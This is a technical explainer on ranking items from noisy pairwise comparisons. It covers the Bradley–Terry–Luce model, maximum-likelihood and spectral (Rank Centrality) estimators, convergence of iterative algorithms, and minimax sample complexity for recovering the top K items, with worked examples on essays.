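# Ranking from pairwise comparisons: optimal error rates and robustness of spectral and maximum-likelihood estimators

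## What does it mean to rank items from noisy pairwise comparisons?

Ranking from pairwise comparisons is the statistical problem of ordering items by quality using only comparisons of two items at a time. The comparisons are noisy, which means the better item usually wins, but not always. The problem arises in chess ratings, consumer research and the marking of schoolwork, and more recently in training and evaluating language models, where people choose between two answers to the same prompt.

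The simplest case is comparative judgement of schoolwork, in which an assessor reads two essays and decides which is better, without marking either. Many assessors do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a score for every essay. A hundred essays form 4,950 possible pairs, so assessors compare only some of them. *Comparative judgement in education research* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb of ten comparisons per essay, or about 1,000 here. Since each comparison involves two essays, each essay is judged about 20 times. No More Marking, a company that has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing this way since 2017, reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that human judges agree about 85% of the time. Some of the 1,000 decisions will therefore contradict each other, with essay A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

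### The Bradley–Terry–Luce model

To get from contradictory verdicts to an order, one needs an assumption about how quality produces verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model. Each item i has a positive weight w_i, and item i beats item j with probability

w_i / (w_i + w_j).

An essay of weight 3 beats an essay of weight 1 three times out of four. The score θ_i = log w_i (logarithms here are natural) is often easier to work with. The probability that item i beats item j is then σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0.

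| Difference in score | Ratio of weights | Chance that the better item wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |

A given difference in score means the same odds anywhere on the scale, which is not true of a given difference in weight. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry advising users to judge differences on the log scale.

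The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for chess tournaments in which some players had met more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, later researchers largely overlooked the paper. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same formula in 1952, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative chance of picking one item over another does not depend on which other items are available.

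Other S-shaped curves can also turn differences into probabilities. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution and usually gives very similar results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments for the logistic choice. One of the oldest, due to the statistician I. J. Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Good showed that this assumption leads to the BTL formula.

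The chain rule also explains why so few comparisons can be enough to rank the items. A hundred essays have 4,950 separate win probabilities, and the model derives all of them from 99 numbers. Comparing A with B and B with C therefore provides information about A and C, even if no assessor ever reads those two together. The same rule prevents the model from representing preferences that truly run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

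### What the comparisons can and cannot fix

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every win probability unchanged, so no amount of data could distinguish the old scores from the new ones. Statisticians say that the scores are identifiable only up to a common shift (on the weight scale, up to a common multiple). The usual remedy is a convention, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero. Zermelo made his weights sum to 100. A score of 1.2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score from the same analysis.

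A worse ambiguity appears when the items split into groups that are never compared with each other. Suppose that assessors compare essays within each of two schools but never across them. Adding 3 to every score in the second school would not change the probability of any verdict the assessors gave, so we can recover the order within each school but not the order between them. In a comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line (an edge) joins any two items that somebody has compared. Ranking all the items requires this graph to be connected, meaning that a path of edges leads from any item to any other. Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, credit this observation to the mathematician Lester Ford, who wrote on the problem in 1957.

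Ford also stated a stronger condition that depends on the results as well as the schedule. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. This condition fails if one essay wins every comparison it enters, because raising that essay's score always improves the model's fit, so no finite score fits best.

Most of the theory assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen at random. In an Erdős–Rényi design, each pair of the n items enters the comparison graph with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the assessors compare each chosen pair L times. The total number of comparisons is then about n²pL/2. With n = 100, p = 0.2 and L = 1, this is about 1,000, the rule of thumb for essays. The theory also assumes that the verdicts are independent and that the choice of pairs does not depend on the items'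 quality. Real schedules often depart from these assumptions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point to clusters of items that are mostly compared with one another, and to items with many more comparisons than others.

If p is too small, the random comparison graph is disconnected, typically because some items have no edges at all. A given item has no edges with probability (1 − p)^(n−1), which is close to e^(−pn), so the expected number of items without a single comparison is about n·e^(−pn). That number falls to 1 when p reaches log n / n. For 100 essays the threshold is 0.046, or between four and five partners per essay. At p = 0.03, the expected number of essays without a comparison is about five; at p = 0.1, it is 0.003. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, therefore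 treat p of at least about log n / n as a basic requirement of the task, whatever the method and however large L is. The requirement is mild, since even a million items need only about 14 partners each.

Once the graph is connected, two features of the true scores determine how hard the problem is. The gap Δ is the difference in score between the K-th and (K+1)-th items, where K is the number of top items one wants to find. With a gap of 0.1, the K-th item beats the (K+1)-th only 52.5% of the time. The dynamic range κ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. When the range is wide, many comparisons provide almost no information because their outcomes are predictable.

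Papers measure the gap and the dynamic range on different scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) uses the log scale for both, as here. Chen and Suh measure the gap in weights, as a fraction of the largest weight. Chen, Fan and colleagues do the same, and use κ for the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. A dynamic range of 2 in scores is a ratio of 7.4 in weights. A gap of 0.1 in scores becomes 0.095 in weights if the K-th item is the strongest of all, but only 0.013 if its score is 2 below the strongest item's.

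### Ways of being wrong

An estimator is any rule that turns comparison results into scores. The two main ones in this field are maximum likelihood and a spectral method, which computes the weights from a random walk. How good an estimator is depends on the goal, and several goals are reasonable.

If the scores themselves matter, the natural measure is an average error over all items, usually the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. This is the ℓ2 error up to a scaling factor. The entrywise error, or ℓ∞ error, is the largest error on any single item. Both require first aligning the estimated and true scores, for example by shifting each set to sum to zero.

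Someone awarding K prizes cares about the set of winners. Exact recovery means identifying the right K items, in any order. Chen, Gao and Zhang argue that real applications can rarely expect this, and they study the share of the top K that is wrong. They add the number of true top-K items the estimate omits to the number of items it wrongly includes, then divide by 2K. If a list of ten contains eight of the true top ten, it omits two items and wrongly includes two, so the share is (2 + 2)/20, or 20%.

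When the whole order matters, the standard measure is Kendall's tau distance, which counts inversions, the pairs of items that the estimate puts in the wrong order. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), by the same three authors, divides this count by n. The result is always at least half the average number of places by which items are out of position, and never more than that average, so it is a reasonable guide to how far a typical item has moved. Other papers divide by the number of pairs, so the divisor needs checking before figures from different papers are compared.

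These measures can disagree sharply. Here are five essays with their true scores, and two estimates of them.

| | True score | Close estimate | Stretched estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Essay B | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Essay C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Essay D | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Essay E | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Entrywise error | | 0.15 | 0.30 |
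| Inversions | | 1 | 0 |

The close estimate has less than half the average error of the stretched one, but it ranks the wrong essay first. The stretched estimate exaggerates every difference and still puts all the essays in the right order. If the goal is to pick the top K essays, the close estimate is wrong for K = 1 and right for K = 2, because its top two are still A and B.

The problem gets worse with more items. An estimate for 1,000 essays could be exactly right about 998 of them and make the same two errors of 0.15 at the top. Its root-mean-square error would be below 0.007, but the winner would still be wrong. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee a correct top K, a point that Chen and Suh make, as do Chen, Fan and colleagues, when they turn to the entrywise error instead. If every score is off by less than half the gap Δ, no item from outside the top K can overtake one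 inside it. In the example, the gap between A and B is 0.2, so an entrywise error below 0.1 would have guaranteed the right winner. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The stretched estimate has larger errors but still ranks the essays correctly, because its errors happen to push them apart.

### Minimax rates

No estimator has the smallest error for every possible set of true scores, because a rule that ignores the data and always reports the same scores is unbeatable when those scores happen to be true. Statisticians therefore commonly judge an estimator by its worst case, meaning its largest expected error over all possible true scores. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve, and the minimax rate describes how this risk shrinks as the data grow, ignoring constant factors. The same idea can be expressed as sample complexity,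 the number of comparisons needed to bring the error down to a given level.

Statisticians usually bound the minimax risk from above and below instead of computing it directly, a standard procedure that Carnegie Mellon's *Minimax Theory* sets out. To prove an upper bound, it is enough to find one estimator and show that its error never exceeds some value. A lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible estimator. A common method is to construct two or more sets of true scores that call for different answers but produce almost the same data. No estimator can reliably distinguish these sets from the data, so none can be right for all of them.

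Kandasamy's lecture notes, *Lower Bounds*, give an example that estimates a coin's chance of heads by the share of heads in m tosses. The expected squared error is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 1/(4m), and this is the upper bound. By averaging over possible coins, Kandasamy then shows that no estimator can have a worst-case error below 1/(4(√m + 1)²). For 100 tosses, the two bounds are 0.0025 and 0.0021. Both shrink in proportion to 1/m, so 1/m is the minimax rate and the share of heads is "rate-optimal". It is not exactly optimal, because an estimator that pulls the observed share slightly towards one half reaches the lower bound. At 100 tosses, that estimator's worst-case error is about a sixth smaller.

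Chen and Suh prove both kinds of bound for ranking. Their upper bound comes from an algorithm that finds the exact top K with high probability once L passes a threshold. Their lower bound shows that when L is below a second threshold, every method has a real chance of failing on the worst-case scores with a given gap. Ignoring smaller terms, the two thresholds depend on n, p and the gap in the same way and differ by a constant factor, so the algorithm is optimal "up to a constant", or order-wise optimal.

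The constants in the two bounds can differ greatly. In Chen and Suh's lower bound, the constant is half the fourth power of the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest, which is about 1/6,000 for a dynamic range of 2. They give no value for the constant in the upper bound. If it were 1, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of at least 6,000, and an organiser with 100 essays could not use the theorem to determine whether 1,000 comparisons are plenty or far too few. The theorem is still a reliable guide to how the required number of comparisons scales.

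Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that maximum likelihood keeps the entrywise error below a constant times √(log n / (npL)), which is the optimal order when the dynamic range stays bounded. For 100 essays with 20 comparisons each, the square root is 0.48. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound. But the rate leaves the constant unspecified, so it does not determine whether the expected error with 20 comparisons each is nearer 0.2 or 2.

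Order-wise optimality is also a poor basis for choosing between methods. Suppose one estimator needs 1,000 comparisons and another needs 5,000. If the ratio stays at five however many items there are, both count as optimal in this sense.

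## How do maximum likelihood and the spectral method turn comparisons into scores?

Both estimators use the same counts. For each pair of items, let m_ij be the number of times item i beat item j, and let N_ij = m_ij + m_ji be the number of comparisons between them. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) is the set of scores that makes these counts most probable. The spectral method builds a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and an item's weight is the share of time the walk spends there. Repeating the spectral calculation with suitable adjustments leads to the MLE.

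### Maximum likelihood

In the BTL model, item i beats item j with probability σ(θ_i − θ_j). Since the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the results together is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

ℓ(θ) = Σ m_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j).

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it includes the wins of i over j and those of j over i. At the maximum of this log-likelihood, its slope in every θ_i is zero. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so each win of i over j adds 1 − σ(θ_i − θ_j) to the slope in θ_i, and each loss subtracts σ(θ_i − θ_j). Adding these up and setting the total to zero gives, for every item i,

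Σ_j m_ij = Σ_j N_ij σ(θ_i − θ_j).

The left side is the number of comparisons that item i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model, given the items it was compared with. The MLE is therefore the set of scores that makes every item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) gives an essay that won 12 of its 20 comparisons a higher score if its opponents were strong than if they were weak. This adjustment does not affect the order in a round robin, where every pair meets equally often. All items then face the same field, and expected wins rise with the score, so the MLE ranks the items by their number of wins. The model determines only the distances between their scores.

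### The information in one comparison

Some comparisons help much more than others to determine the scores. Suppose the true difference between two items is t = θ_i − θ_j, and let Y be 1 if item i wins and 0 if it loses. The derivative of the log-probability of the result with respect to t is Y − σ(t). Its mean is zero, and its variance is

σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = σ'(t).

This variance is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can determine an unknown quantity. If the only data are m comparisons of this pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(m σ'(t)).

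| Difference in score | Information per comparison | Comparisons worth 100 between equal items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 3,760 |

For large differences, σ'(t) is close to e^(−|t|), so the information falls exponentially. The favourite wins almost every time whether the difference is 4 or 5, so the results barely distinguish them. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons if the two items have equal scores, but about 2,200 if their scores differ by 3.

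The same quantity determines the curvature of the log-likelihood. Along any direction in the space of scores, the second derivative of ℓ is minus the sum over pairs of N_ij σ'(θ_i − θ_j) times the squared rate at which θ_i − θ_j changes. It is never positive, and if the comparison graph is connected, it is zero only when all the scores shift equally. Requiring the scores to sum to zero rules out such a shift, so the log-likelihood has at most one maximum, and an algorithm that keeps increasing it cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

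### When no finite scores fit best

The likelihood may have no maximum. An essay that wins every comparison has no finite best score, and the same is true of a group of items that has never lost to an item outside the group.

Ford's condition rules this out, since it requires that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the scores spread out without limit, some gap between neighbours in the sorted list must also grow without limit. By Ford's condition, some item below that gap has beaten an item above it. The probability of that result tends to zero, so the log-likelihood tends to minus infinity. The maximum must therefore lie at finite scores. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give an equivalent condition, which is that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other, where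 the first item beat a second, the second beat a third, and so on.

Ford's condition can easily fail in small samples. An essay with a 95% chance of winning each of its 20 comparisons wins all of them, violating the condition, with probability 0.36. Bong and Rinaldo prove that the condition fails with probability at most 2/√n if the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix is at least 2 log n. This matrix combines the information from all the comparisons, and the eigenvalue is low when some items have only weak links to the rest.

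For 100 essays, the eigenvalue must reach 9.2. A single round robin of 4,950 comparisons achieves this if the dynamic range is at most about 2.2, and the chance of failure is then at most 20%. With 1,000 comparisons, the eigenvalue cannot exceed about 5 under any schedule, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The MLE may still exist, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which subtracts a penalty (λ/2) Σ θ_i² from the log-likelihood, where λ is a positive number. Infinite scores now carry an infinite penalty, so there is always exactly one best set of scores. The equation for item i becomes

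observed wins − expected wins = λθ_i.

A strong item therefore has fewer expected wins than it actually had, and a weak item has more. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons. The unpenalised estimate of the difference between their scores is infinite, but with λ = 1 the scores are 1.06 and −1.06, and the estimated chance that A wins is 89%.

Fang and colleagues point out that the ridge solution is also the most probable set of scores given the data, under a Bayesian prior that is normal around zero (here with variance 1/λ). Another prior has the same effect as adding fictitious results to the data, such as one win and one loss for every item against an imaginary opponent with score 0.

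The theory gives only limited guidance on choosing λ. Chen and colleagues set it to an unspecified constant times √(np log n / L). For 100 essays with p = 0.2 and L = 1, the square root is 9.6, and the choice of constant matters more than the formula. With a constant of 1, an essay could have a score of 1 only if it won nearly ten more of its roughly 20 comparisons than the model predicts.

### The spectral method

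Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, build a random walk over the items. Let d be the largest number of different opponents that any item has. At each step, the walk moves from item i to an opponent j with probability

P_ij = (1/d) · m_ji / N_ij,

where m_ji / N_ij is the share of their comparisons that j won. With the remaining probability the walk stays at i. Dividing by d ensures that the probabilities of leaving an item never add up to more than 1. A larger d would only make the walk stand still more often, without changing the share of time it spends at each item in the long run.

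With unlimited data, the share of comparisons that j wins against i is w_j / (w_i + w_j). Multiplying the probability of moving from i to j by the weight w_i gives

w_i P_ij = (1/d) · w_i w_j / (w_i + w_j).

The right side stays the same if i and j trade places, so w_i P_ij = w_j P_ji. This is called detailed balance. If many walkers are spread over the items in proportion to the weights, then in each step as many move from i to j as from j to i, so the number at each item does not change. The weights, divided by their sum, are therefore a stationary distribution of the walk, meaning one that a step leaves unchanged. If the comparison graph is connected, it is the only stationary distribution.

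With finite data, the observed shares differ from the true probabilities, so detailed balance usually fails. The estimator is the stationary distribution of the walk built from the observed shares. We can compute it by starting from any distribution and repeatedly applying the step probabilities. The method is called spectral because this distribution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix.

Every item must have the same divisor d. If each item's divisor were instead its own number of opponents d_i, the scores would be proportional to d_i w_i, which would overrate items with many opponents. An earlier Markov-chain method by Dwork and colleagues does use d_i. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that this method's error did not vanish however many times they compared each pair, whereas the error of Rank Centrality fell in proportion to 1/√L.

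The walk also needs Ford's condition. If no item in a group has ever lost to an item outside it, the walk can enter the group but cannot leave. Every item outside then gets weight zero, which corresponds to the infinite score difference that maximum likelihood produces on the same data.

Even when the condition holds, an item with few results can distort the ranking. Negahban and colleagues ranked drivers from the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, after removing four who had finished last in every race they entered. Rank Centrality put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett in the top two places, although each had raced only once. The method treats a single meeting as a 100% success rate for the winner and gives it as much influence as a record from 36 races. They also describe a regularised version, which adds a small constant to each item's win count in a pair and so pulls their shares of wins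 towards one half.

### Three items by hand

Suppose A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 6 of 10, and A beats C in 8 of 10. Each item has two opponents, so d = 2. The walk moves between the items with these probabilities:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the stationary distribution, the flow out of each item equals the flow into it. For A this means 0.3π_A = 0.3π_B + 0.4π_C, and for C it means 0.7π_C = 0.1π_A + 0.2π_B. These equations give π_A : π_B : π_C = 29 : 17 : 9, so the spectral weights are (0.527, 0.309, 0.164).

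For the MLE, the observed wins are 14 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C. Because B won exactly half of its comparisons, its equation makes the difference between A and B equal to the difference between B and C, which we call x. The equation for A is then σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.4. With r = e^(−x), this becomes 7r³ + 2r² + 2r − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is r = 0.562, so x = 0.576. The weights are in the ratio 1 : r : r², which gives (0.532, 0.299, 0.168) after rounding.

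The estimates differ because no set of weights fits all three results, and each method spreads the misfit differently. Odds of 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C imply odds of 2.25 for A over C, but the observed odds are 4. If they had been 2.25, both methods would have returned weights in the ratio 9 : 6 : 4.

| Result | Observed wins | Expected under the MLE | Expected under the spectral weights |
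|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 6.40 | 6.30 |
| B over C | 6 | 6.40 | 6.54 |
| A over C | 8 | 7.60 | 7.63 |

The excess of i over j is i's observed wins over j minus its expected wins. Under maximum likelihood, each item's excesses add up to zero. Balancing the flows in the random walk gives the same condition, except that each excess is first multiplied by w_i + w_j, the pair's combined weight. This weight is 0.84 for A and B but 0.47 for B and C, so the spectral estimate fits the result between A and B more closely and the result between B and C less closely.

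In this example, the two estimates of θ_A − θ_B, 0.576 and 0.534, differ by far less than the standard error from all 30 comparisons, which is about 0.55. The observed results are only 0.6% more probable under the MLE than under the spectral weights. This example doesn't show which estimator is more accurate in general.

Errors among weak items can also look small on the weight scale. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example of this. With one choice of numbers, the true weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the estimates are 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025. The errors add up to only 0.05, but the estimated chance that the second item beats the third is 75% instead of 50%. On the score scale, the estimated difference between these two items is off by 1.1.

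### From the spectral weights to the MLE

The extra factor w_i + w_j suggests how to get from one estimate to the other. Written in weights, the condition for the MLE is

Σ_j m_ij w_j / (w_i + w_j) = Σ_j m_ji w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, noticed that this equation is a balance of flows. In a continuous-time random walk that moves from i to j at the rate m_ji / (w_i + w_j), the left side is the total flow into item i and the right side is the total flow out. The MLE is therefore the stationary distribution of this walk.

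The rates depend on the weights being estimated, so Maystre and Grossglauser start with equal weights, compute the stationary distribution, use it as the new weights to update the rates, and repeat. They prove that this procedure converges to the MLE whenever Ford's condition holds. In the first round, the equal weights make all the denominators the same, so the rates are proportional to the numbers of wins. If every compared pair has met equally often, this round is exactly Rank Centrality.

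For the three items, the first round gives (0.5273, 0.3091, 0.1636), as before. The second gives (0.5328, 0.2993, 0.1679), and the third gives (0.5324, 0.2993, 0.1683), which agrees with the MLE to four decimal places.

The derivation also suggests improving Rank Centrality, when some pairs have met more often than others, by basing the rates on the number of wins rather than the share. A pair with 36 meetings then has more influence than a pair with one. The link is specific to the BTL model and its extensions to choices among several items. Maystre and Grossglauser note that Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve, has no such interpretation.

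### Computing the maximum-likelihood scores

The method in Zermelo's original paper is simpler, because it never solves for a stationary distribution. It rearranges the equation for expected wins so that w_i stands alone on the left:

w_i ← (wins of item i) / Σ_j [N_ij / (w_i + w_j)].

The algorithm starts with any positive weights, computes the right side for every item, and repeats with the results as the new weights. The likelihood never falls, and if Ford's condition holds, the weights converge to the MLE from any starting point, though convergence can be slow.

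Gradient ascent is a common alternative. It moves every score a small distance in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that its guaranteed speed matches that of Zermelo's method up to a constant factor. They also describe the Elo chess rating system as a version of gradient ascent that handles one game at a time. After each game, the winner's rating rises in proportion to 1 minus its predicted chance of winning, and the loser's falls by the same amount. With a fixed step size, the ratings keep moving after every game instead of settling at the MLE.

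In 2023 the physicist Mark Newman proposed a different rearrangement, which starts from the balance of flows:

w_i ← Σ_j [m_ij w_j / (w_i + w_j)] / Σ_j [m_ji / (w_i + w_j)].

In the three-item example, Newman's method gets close to the MLE in far fewer passes than Zermelo's. The table shows the estimated weight of A after each pass, starting from equal weights. The MLE of this weight is 0.532.

| Pass | Zermelo | Newman, one item at a time | Repeated spectral step |
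|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.501 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.536 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.532 |

Each pass of the repeated spectral step takes more computation because it includes finding a stationary distribution. But Maystre and Grossglauser found the method consistently faster than the competing methods of the time on five real datasets.

Newman's formula can update the items one at a time, using each new weight immediately, or all at once from the old weights. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that this choice can determine whether the method works. They study the convergence factor, which is the amount each pass multiplies the error by once the weights are close to the MLE. The error shrinks if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

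Newman's iteration can fail to converge when it updates all weights at once, even with only two items. If A beats B in 6 of 10 comparisons, the correct ratio w_A / w_B is 1.5, and Newman's formula reduces to w_A ← 1.5 w_B and w_B ← w_A / 1.5. Starting from equal weights, updating both at once makes the ratio alternate between 2.25 and 1 forever. Updating w_A first, then using its new value to update w_B, gives the correct ratio after one pass.

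The same stalling occurs in any bipartite comparison graph, where the items form two sets and every comparison is between the sets. Test data have this structure when each student's answer counts as a contest between the student and the question. Han and colleagues prove that, if the results on such a graph match the model's expected values, the simultaneous version has a convergence factor of exactly 1. They also construct an example with twenty items in a circle, where each item always beats the next. Ford's condition holds and Zermelo's method converges slowly, but Newman's simultaneous version diverges. Such cyclic results are very unlikely under the BTL model, so the bipartite case matters more in practice.

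Updating one item at a time avoids both failures. Newman proved that this version converges from any starting point, and Han and colleagues later measured how much time it saves. In their simulations of 500 items, with p = 0.05, L = 100 and a typical dynamic range of about 3.2, the convergence factor was 0.85 for Zermelo's method and 0.15 for Newman's. At these rates, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 85 passes with Zermelo's method and seven or eight with Newman's.

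The advantage is smaller when the items form two clusters with few comparisons between them. In the simulations with clusters and the same spread of scores, the factors were 0.93 and 0.71, which correspond to roughly 180 and 40 passes. Both methods slow down because only the few pairs that connect the clusters provide information about their relative strength.

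## How many comparisons does it take to find the top K items?

If the dynamic range stays bounded as the number of items n grows, finding the exact top K takes about n log n / Δ² comparisons. Both the MLE and the spectral method find the right K items with high probability when given a large enough multiple of this number. Every method fails on some set of scores if the number of comparisons is a small enough fraction of it. Chen and Suh proved this lower bound in 2015, and also proved an upper bound for an algorithm that combines the two methods. Proofs that each method works on its own followed between 2016 and 2021.

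Each item takes part in about npL comparisons, so an equivalent condition is that npLΔ² exceeds a constant times log n. The theorems don't specify the constant. The table uses n log n / Δ² with a constant of 1, so it shows how the required number of comparisons grows but not its actual value.

| Items | Gap Δ | n log n / Δ² | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 173,000 | 345 |
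| 1,000 | 0.1 | 691,000 | 1,382 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2,763,000 | 5,526 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1,520,000 | 1,520 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9,210,000 | 1,842 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed, while doubling the number of items slightly more than doubles it. With 1,000 items and a gap of 0.1, the formula requires more comparisons than the 499,500 possible pairs, so some pairs must be compared more than once. For 100 essays and 1,000 comparisons, the formula gives a gap of 0.68, at which the better essay wins 66% of the time. K does not appear in the formula, so finding the best item and finding the best half take the same number of comparisons up to a constant factor.

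The gap here is between scores rather than weights, which changes the result only by a constant factor when the dynamic range is bounded.

### Why fewer comparisons are not enough

A rough calculation explains both the 1/Δ² and the logarithm. A comparison between items of nearly equal strength has a Fisher information of 0.25, so an item's score estimated from npL comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√(npL). For 1,382 comparisons this is 0.054, and the standard error of the difference between two such items is 0.076. If the K-th item had only one rival, 0.1 below it, the estimates would reverse their order about 9% of the time. To make the standard error small compared with Δ, npL must be of order 1/Δ².

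The logarithm arises because many items may score just below the top K. Suppose that K = 10 and that all 990 other items score exactly 0.1 below the top ten. The largest of 990 independent normal errors is on average about 3.2 standard errors above zero, which is 0.17 here and exceeds the 0.1 gap. The estimates will therefore almost certainly place some lower item above one of the top ten. The largest of n such errors grows like √(2 log n) standard errors, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that, so it is proportional to log n.

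This calculation applies to estimators whose errors are roughly normal, but Chen and Suh's proof covers every possible method. They consider an easier version of the problem, in which the analyst already knows the two scores and nine of the ten winners, and only has to find the tenth among the remaining 991 items.

Only comparisons that involve A or B help decide which of the two candidates is the winner, because the other win probabilities are the same either way. There are about 2npL of these comparisons. In most of them, the win probability is 52.5% if one candidate is the winner and 50% if the other is. Each comparison therefore raises the log-likelihood of the true case relative to the false one by about Δ²/8 on average, or 0.00125, and together they raise it by about npLΔ²/4.

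Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a probability of error. If M candidates are equally likely, any method picks a wrong one with probability at least

1 − (npLΔ²/4 + log 2) / log M.

Here M is 991, and log M is 6.9. With 1,382 comparisons per item, this bound is about 40%, so 691,000 comparisons are too few. Getting the bound below 10% takes at least 2,200 comparisons per item, or 1.1 million in total. Chen and Suh use a looser estimate of the evidence in each comparison so that their bound covers a wider range of weights. But M is at least n/2 for every K, so npLΔ² must still grow in proportion to log n.

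Jang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that any schedule fixed in advance needs at least a constant times n log n / Δ² comparisons. An organiser who chooses each pair based on earlier results can sometimes need fewer, by concentrating on items near the boundary between the top K and the rest. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give an adaptive procedure that attains the theoretical minimum, including the constant, as the permitted chance of error tends to zero.

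### Why a small average error does not settle the matter

The first upper bounds were on the average error. Negahban and colleagues measured it as the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, divided by the length of the true one. They proved that for Rank Centrality on an Erdős–Rényi design, this relative error is at most a constant times √(log n / (npL)). They also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case error below a constant times 1/√(npL). Chen, Fan and colleagues later removed the logarithm from the upper bound, which showed that the spectral method is rate-optimal for the average error.

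A small average error does not guarantee the right top K, because a single item's error can be √n times as large as the average. With 1,382 comparisons per item, the root-mean-square error in the example is about 0.054, so one item could be off by 1.7, or 17 times the gap.

Guaranteeing the top K from such a bound alone would require the average error to be √n times smaller, which would take n times as many comparisons. For 1,000 items, that would mean 691 million comparisons instead of 691,000.

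In practice, the errors are far more even than this. Chen, Fan and colleagues simulated 200 items with weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, and found that the relative entrywise errors were not much larger than the relative average errors. It still had to be proved that no item has a much larger error than the rest.

### Correcting one item at a time

Chen and Suh solved this problem by adding a second stage to the spectral method. Their algorithm, Spectral MLE, randomly splits the compared pairs in half and runs Rank Centrality on the first half to get initial weights. It then uses the second half to correct weights that are far off.

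In each round, the algorithm finds the weight for each item that makes the item's results most probable, assuming its opponents' current weights are correct. If this differs from the item's current weight by more than a threshold, the new weight replaces the old one. The threshold starts high and gradually falls to the order of √(log n / (npL)), so the early rounds correct only the largest errors. The number of rounds is of order log n.

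This works because the initial average error is already small. An item's new weight depends on its opponents' weights only through a kind of average over all of them, so a few bad ones do little harm. Leaving out constants, the largest error after a round is at most

√(log n / (npL)) + (log n / (np)) × the largest error before it.

With 1,000 items and p = 0.25, the factor log n / (np) is 0.028, so large errors shrink quickly until only the first term remains. The factor is close to 1 near the connectivity threshold, so the theorem requires p to be a sufficiently large multiple of log n / n.

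Splitting the data makes the two stages independent and simplifies the proof, but Chen and Suh recommend using all the data in both stages because this gave slightly better results in their experiments. In simulations with 100 items, Spectral MLE had a smaller entrywise error than Rank Centrality in every configuration they tried. The advantage was largest when both p and L were small. These results did not establish whether the second stage was necessary.

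### The spectral method without a second stage

Jang and colleagues partly answered this by proving that Rank Centrality alone needs only the optimal order of comparisons if p is at least a constant times √(log n / n). If the constant is 1, this minimum p gives each item about 83 opponents when there are 1,000 items, compared with seven at the connectivity threshold. For a million items, the numbers are about 3,700 and 14.

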